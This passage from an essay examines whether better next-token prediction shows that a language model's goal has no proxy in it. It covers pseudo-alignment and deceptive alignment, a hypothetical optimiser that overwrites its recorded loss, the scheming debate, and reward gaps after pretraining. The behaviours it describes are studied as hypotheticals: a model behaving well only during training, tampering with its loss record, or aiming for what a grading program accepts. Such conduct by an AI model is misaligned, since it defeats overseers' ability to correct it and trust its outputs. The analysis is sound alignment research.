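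Suppose a model has to add 36 and 59. One heuristic might favour answers in the nineties because the numbers are close to 40 and 60, and another might favour answers that end in 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. Together they give 95, although neither is a method of addition. A collection of heuristics can be far smaller than the table of worked sums in Gwern's argument and still cover most of the sums that people write.

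A falling loss on arithmetic text is therefore good evidence that the model gives better answers to sums, but it doesn't show whether the model uses column addition or a growing set of heuristics. Testing it on sums with longer numbers and many carries could help show which, though a model that passes may still use heuristics that nobody has thought to test for.

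## Does better prediction show that a model's objective has no proxy in it?

A model that adds 36 and 59 using heuristics can get the answer wrong without pursuing any goal. On the stronger reading of the scaling argument, further training would correct a model's goals as well as its heuristics.

### What would a language model need in order to have a goal?

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its internal structure, so we can't tell from behaviour alone whether a model is one. They distinguish the objective a system uses in its search from its behavioural objective, the goal an observer would infer from its actions. Every object has a behavioural objective, even one that does no search, such as a brick. A language model would have a proxy objective only if its layers searched through options while computing the next token's probabilities, and ranked those options by something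 other than accurate prediction.

A toy model in the same paper suggests when training would produce such a search. It measures optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidates. Training applies P bits in total, and there are N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Building a network that can do x bits of search when it runs uses up f(x) of the P bits. The optimisation applied to each situation is then

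(P − f(x))/N + x

Training must divide its remaining effort among all N situations, while the network can apply its whole search to the current one. If each bit of search uses up c bits of training effort, so that f(x) = cx, more search helps whenever N is larger than c.

Web text covers a huge range of situations, which favours search in the toy model. People also wrote most of it, and predicting someone who plans may require mechanisms that the network could reuse to make its own plans. But real situations overlap far more than the toy model assumes, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to search before each token. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected learned optimisers to appear mainly in systems more advanced than those that existed then, and said the conditions for them were very poorly understood.

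### How a wrong goal can score well

A learned optimiser is pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the training objective on the training data but not on all the data it might later encounter. It is robustly aligned if the two agree there as well. The main kind of pseudo-alignment is proxy alignment, which Hubinger and colleagues illustrate with cleaning robots. One robot's objective is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. This keeps the floors clean until the robot finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. Another robot's objective is to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner, and it cleans well until it comes across the soil in a potted plant. In both cases, the robot's behaviour in training raises both its own score and the trainer's, but in a new setting it can raise its own score without raising the trainer's.

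A network may also be unable to represent the training objective exactly, so that its goal can only approximate it. More capacity would help in that case. In another of their cases, more capability makes things worse. A robot whose goal is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence could be an excellent cleaner if it mistakenly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. Once it learns that the dirt still exists, it stops cleaning. If this happens during training, the loss rises and training can correct the robot, but if it happens afterwards, the robot is not corrected.

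Proxies also have advantages that training may favour. They save computation, because the network doesn't have to work out how each action affects a distant objective. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to reason that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Avoiding pain takes much less computation. There are also many more wrong objectives than right ones, so some of the wrong ones are likely to be simpler.

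### The argument from continued training

According to the scaling argument, varied enough data would expose a proxy despite these advantages, and training would then replace it with the real objective. Hubinger and colleagues accept part of this, finding it plausible that, after enough training in sufficiently diverse environments, the network will have to represent the training objective in full. They also expect a network to first become competent at pursuing proxies and perhaps become better aligned later, because it needs extra machinery to relate the proxies to the real objective.

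The computer engineer Wei Dai put the argument to Evan Hubinger in an online exchange in 2019. Hubinger expected learned goals to be simple, fast to compute and easy to specify in terms of the network's inputs, as pain is for people. Dai asked whether training wouldn't eventually replace such goals with one that referred to the loss itself, since that goal would lead to better predictions on diverse enough data. He added that training might well produce something else first, such as a network that only acts as if it had the right goal.

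The winning goal Dai had in mind was a low value in the part of the computer's memory that records the loss. An optimiser with this goal would predict as well as it could for as long as prediction was the best way to lower that value. If it became capable enough to interfere with the computer, it might overwrite the value instead. Hubinger thought this unlikely, because such a goal requires a complex model of the machine. Still, "the real objective" is ambiguous. A network that aimed for accurate prediction and one that aimed for a low recorded loss would give the same probabilities on every training document, unless the second could tamper with the record. Continued training could therefore remove every crude proxy and leave a goal that nobody intended.

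### Two predictors with the same loss

Suppose a corpus contains many correctly worked sums. Two learned optimisers predict the number after each equals sign by ranking the candidates. The transcriber ranks them by how likely the sum's writer is to write them, and the calculator by whether they are correct. Each gives its top candidate a probability of 0.98 and spreads the other 0.02 evenly over a hundred other numbers. Both have a loss of 0.02 nats on every sum in the corpus.

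After training, the transcriber and the calculator both receive a pupil's worksheet that reads "7 + 5 = 13, 8 + 6 = 15, 9 + 4 =". The pupil's answers are always one too high. The transcriber, which learned from other documents that writers repeat their habits, gives 14 a probability of 0.98. The calculator gives 13 a probability of 0.98 and 14 a probability of 0.0002. If the pupil writes 14, the transcriber's loss is again 0.02 nats and the calculator's is 8.5. The calculator has a proxy objective, because its objective is to give correct sums and the training objective is to predict text, but no measurement on the corpus could have revealed this.

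More varied data would reveal it. If one token in 100,000 were a wrong answer of this kind, the calculator's average loss would be 0.000085 nats higher than the transcriber's. That is about a three-thousandth of Chinchilla's reducible loss, far too little to see in a scaling curve. But training adjusts the network after individual batches of text, and a corpus of Chinchilla's size would contain 14 million such answers. The calculator seems very unlikely to stay unchanged after that many corrections.

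But the corrections needn't turn the calculator into the transcriber. Training could keep the goal of true sums and add an exception for pupils' worksheets. The amended calculator would match the transcriber on answer keys and worksheets, but it would still go wrong on fraudulent accounts if the corpus had none. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem unidentifiability. When several objectives fit the data, most of them are wrong, because each one except the intended objective is a way of being pseudo-aligned.

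They consider choosing the training situations adversarially, so that every objective easier to find than the real one fails in at least one of them. If ease of finding depends on description length, they argue, this gets exponentially harder as the real objective gets more complex. An objective that takes 30 bits to describe has about a billion shorter rivals. That count somewhat overstates the difficulty, because one document can rule out many rivals at once. If each new document ruled out half of the remaining rivals, about 30 documents would be enough. The rivals that matter are those that agree with the real objective on all the text anyone has thought to include.

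The predictions also don't show whether the calculator has a goal at all. An ordinary adding routine, with no search and no ranking of candidates, would give the same probabilities, so it would be a predictive proxy with the same loss on every document. The orbit and path-finding experiments could find substitutes for a known rule by testing models on unusual cases, but a similar test here wouldn't show whether an objective produced the wrong answers.

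### Serving the training objective for another reason

More data can in principle expose the calculator, but not an optimiser that has some other goal and predicts well because doing so serves that goal. Hubinger and colleagues call this case deceptive alignment. They distinguish a network that has internalised the training objective as its own goal from one that merely models the objective, as it might model any other fact about the world.

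Their example is an agent on a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. The agent runs five times, and training can change it only after the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, training replaces its goal with A, and it reaches B once in total. If it goes to A on both training runs, it keeps its goal and can go to B on the remaining three. An agent that knows all this and plans well will therefore behave perfectly throughout training.

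A language model of this kind would assign the same probabilities as the transcriber to answer keys, worksheets and anything else in the corpus. The two would therefore have the same loss, and even a predictive gap of zero would not distinguish them.

For this to happen, the network's goal would have to extend beyond the next parameter update, and the network would have to model the training objective and expect that training will eventually stop threatening its goal. According to Hubinger and colleagues, long training on diverse tasks may then correct the goal, make the network pursue whatever it models the training objective to be, or leave the wrong goal in place. Once a network behaves perfectly for instrumental reasons, its goal hardly affects its outputs, so training puts little pressure on the goal to change.

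The paper gives arguments on both sides about which is most likely. Many wrong goals lead to deceptive alignment, and the network doesn't have to store the training objective if it can infer it from its inputs. After a visible failure, an update could also improve the network's planning, so that it makes no more detectable mistakes, without changing its goal. On the other hand, looking for opportunities to defect takes computation that an honest predictor can use for predicting. In a network of fixed size, the deceptive version might therefore have a slightly higher loss, and training would tend to remove it. Nobody knows how much extra computation deception would take, and on complex tasks it could be small compared with the computation the task itself needs. The paper describes its analysis as speculative.

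### Does gradient descent find the algorithm with the lowest loss?

Both sides of this debate often compare algorithms by their loss. Some argue that training will produce an honest predictor because it gets a lower loss than any crude proxy, while others argue that training may produce a deceptive optimiser, which also beats a crude proxy. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objected to this reasoning in a discussion of Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming, another name for such deception. In Turner's view, people describe an algorithm in English, think of another that would get a lower loss, and conclude that gradient descent would favour the second, but loss doesn't constrain training that tightly.

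Gradient descent changes the parameters a little at a time to reduce the loss on the current batch, rather than comparing finished algorithms. Turner pointed out that developers often stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. He also cited distillation, in which a small network learns to copy a larger one's probabilities. The small network can end up with a substantially lower loss than if it had been trained from scratch on the original data. When that happens, ordinary training has missed a better setting of the parameters. Training also missed a better setting in the path-finding models, which failed to learn a solution that their architecture could represent.

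Hubinger replied that training selects for some combination of low loss and what the network learns easily. Since nobody knows the exact balance, he thought it reasonable to assume a certain level of performance and ask which algorithm is the easiest way to reach it. Turner doubted that anyone knows that training selects for such a combination in the sense the argument requires. Carlsmith's report discusses the question in terms of "slack", meaning how much worse one algorithm can perform than another without training selecting against it.

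The objection makes deceptive alignment less certain, but it also weakens the claim that scaling leads to the right goal. If gradient descent can miss an algorithm that has a lower loss, the fact that an honest predictor would have the lowest loss is weak evidence that a trained model is an honest predictor.

### Predictors without goals of their own

All of this assumes that the network has a goal. *Simulators* (janus, 2022) argues that a pretrained language model is better understood as a simulator. It can continue a text as many different characters would, and some of them have goals, but these goals belong to the characters. Consider a model that continues the record of a chess game. To predict strong players, it may have to search for good moves for White and Black in turn. The search would have a clear objective at each move, but that objective would switch sides every move and disappear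 when the game ended. Finding such a search wouldn't show that the model as a whole prefers either player to win.

This view fits the training objective well, because favouring some outcome can only raise the expected loss, but a small bias raises it very little. Suppose a model gives the true probabilities a weight of 99% at each token and gives the other 1% to whichever token would serve some goal. Its predictive gap is then at most −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per token. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, the model would choose about ten to serve the goal. Training would push against this bias, but a low average loss wouldn't show that training had removed it. A bias that appeared only in contexts absent from the corpus wouldn't raise the training loss at all.

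*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger and four others, takes a similar view of pretrained models as predictors and examines how to use them safely. The paper argues that because prediction is such a simple objective, predictive models are the easiest case its authors know of for getting a network to have the intended goal. This weakens the 2019 argument that proxies have an advantage because they are simpler than the real objective. But prediction may not be simple to represent inside a network, which would need some way to specify which text to predict. The paper also warns that accurate prediction can itself be dangerous. Even a model with no proxy objective, when asked for an exceptionally capable piece of work, might predict that a malign AI system would have written it, and imitate that system.

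Another reason to doubt that pretraining produces deceptive goals is that the text already exists. The next token is the one the author wrote, whatever the model predicted, so a network can't make later tokens easier to predict by giving a poor forecast now. It can compute something at one position that helps it at later ones, but this doesn't change the text. Giving up accuracy for a later benefit therefore only raises the loss, and training should work against it.

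Deception would also require both a goal that outlasts training and information about the training process, and a little of one brings no benefit without the other. Gradient descent responds to the immediate effect of each small change, so the eventual benefits of deception would not cause it to build up either one. This is a good argument about pretraining, though either property could arise for a different reason. The web contains a lot of text about language models, and information about how developers train them helps to predict that text. Long-range goals are harder to explain this way, because a network has to represent the ambitions of the people it predicts but can do so without adopting them.

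### Goals acquired after pretraining

Developers rarely deploy a model straight after pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. A program rewarded the model's written solutions to problems for correct final answers and for keeping to a required format. R1-Zero's share of correct first attempts on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. For R1, the released assistant, the researchers combined two stages of reinforcement learning with two stages of training on example answers.

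The rewards in this phase don't depend on how likely a human would have been to write the same text. The model also continues its own words, so a token that is unlikely in human writing can lead to a rewarded answer hundreds of tokens later. The argument that a poor prediction now can't bring a later benefit applies to pretraining but fails here, at least within a single solution.

This training can also create a new gap between objectives. A model that aims for a correct answer and one that aims for an answer the program accepts receive the same reward until the program makes a mistake. The pretraining loss curve would not show either goal, because the developers recorded it before this training began.
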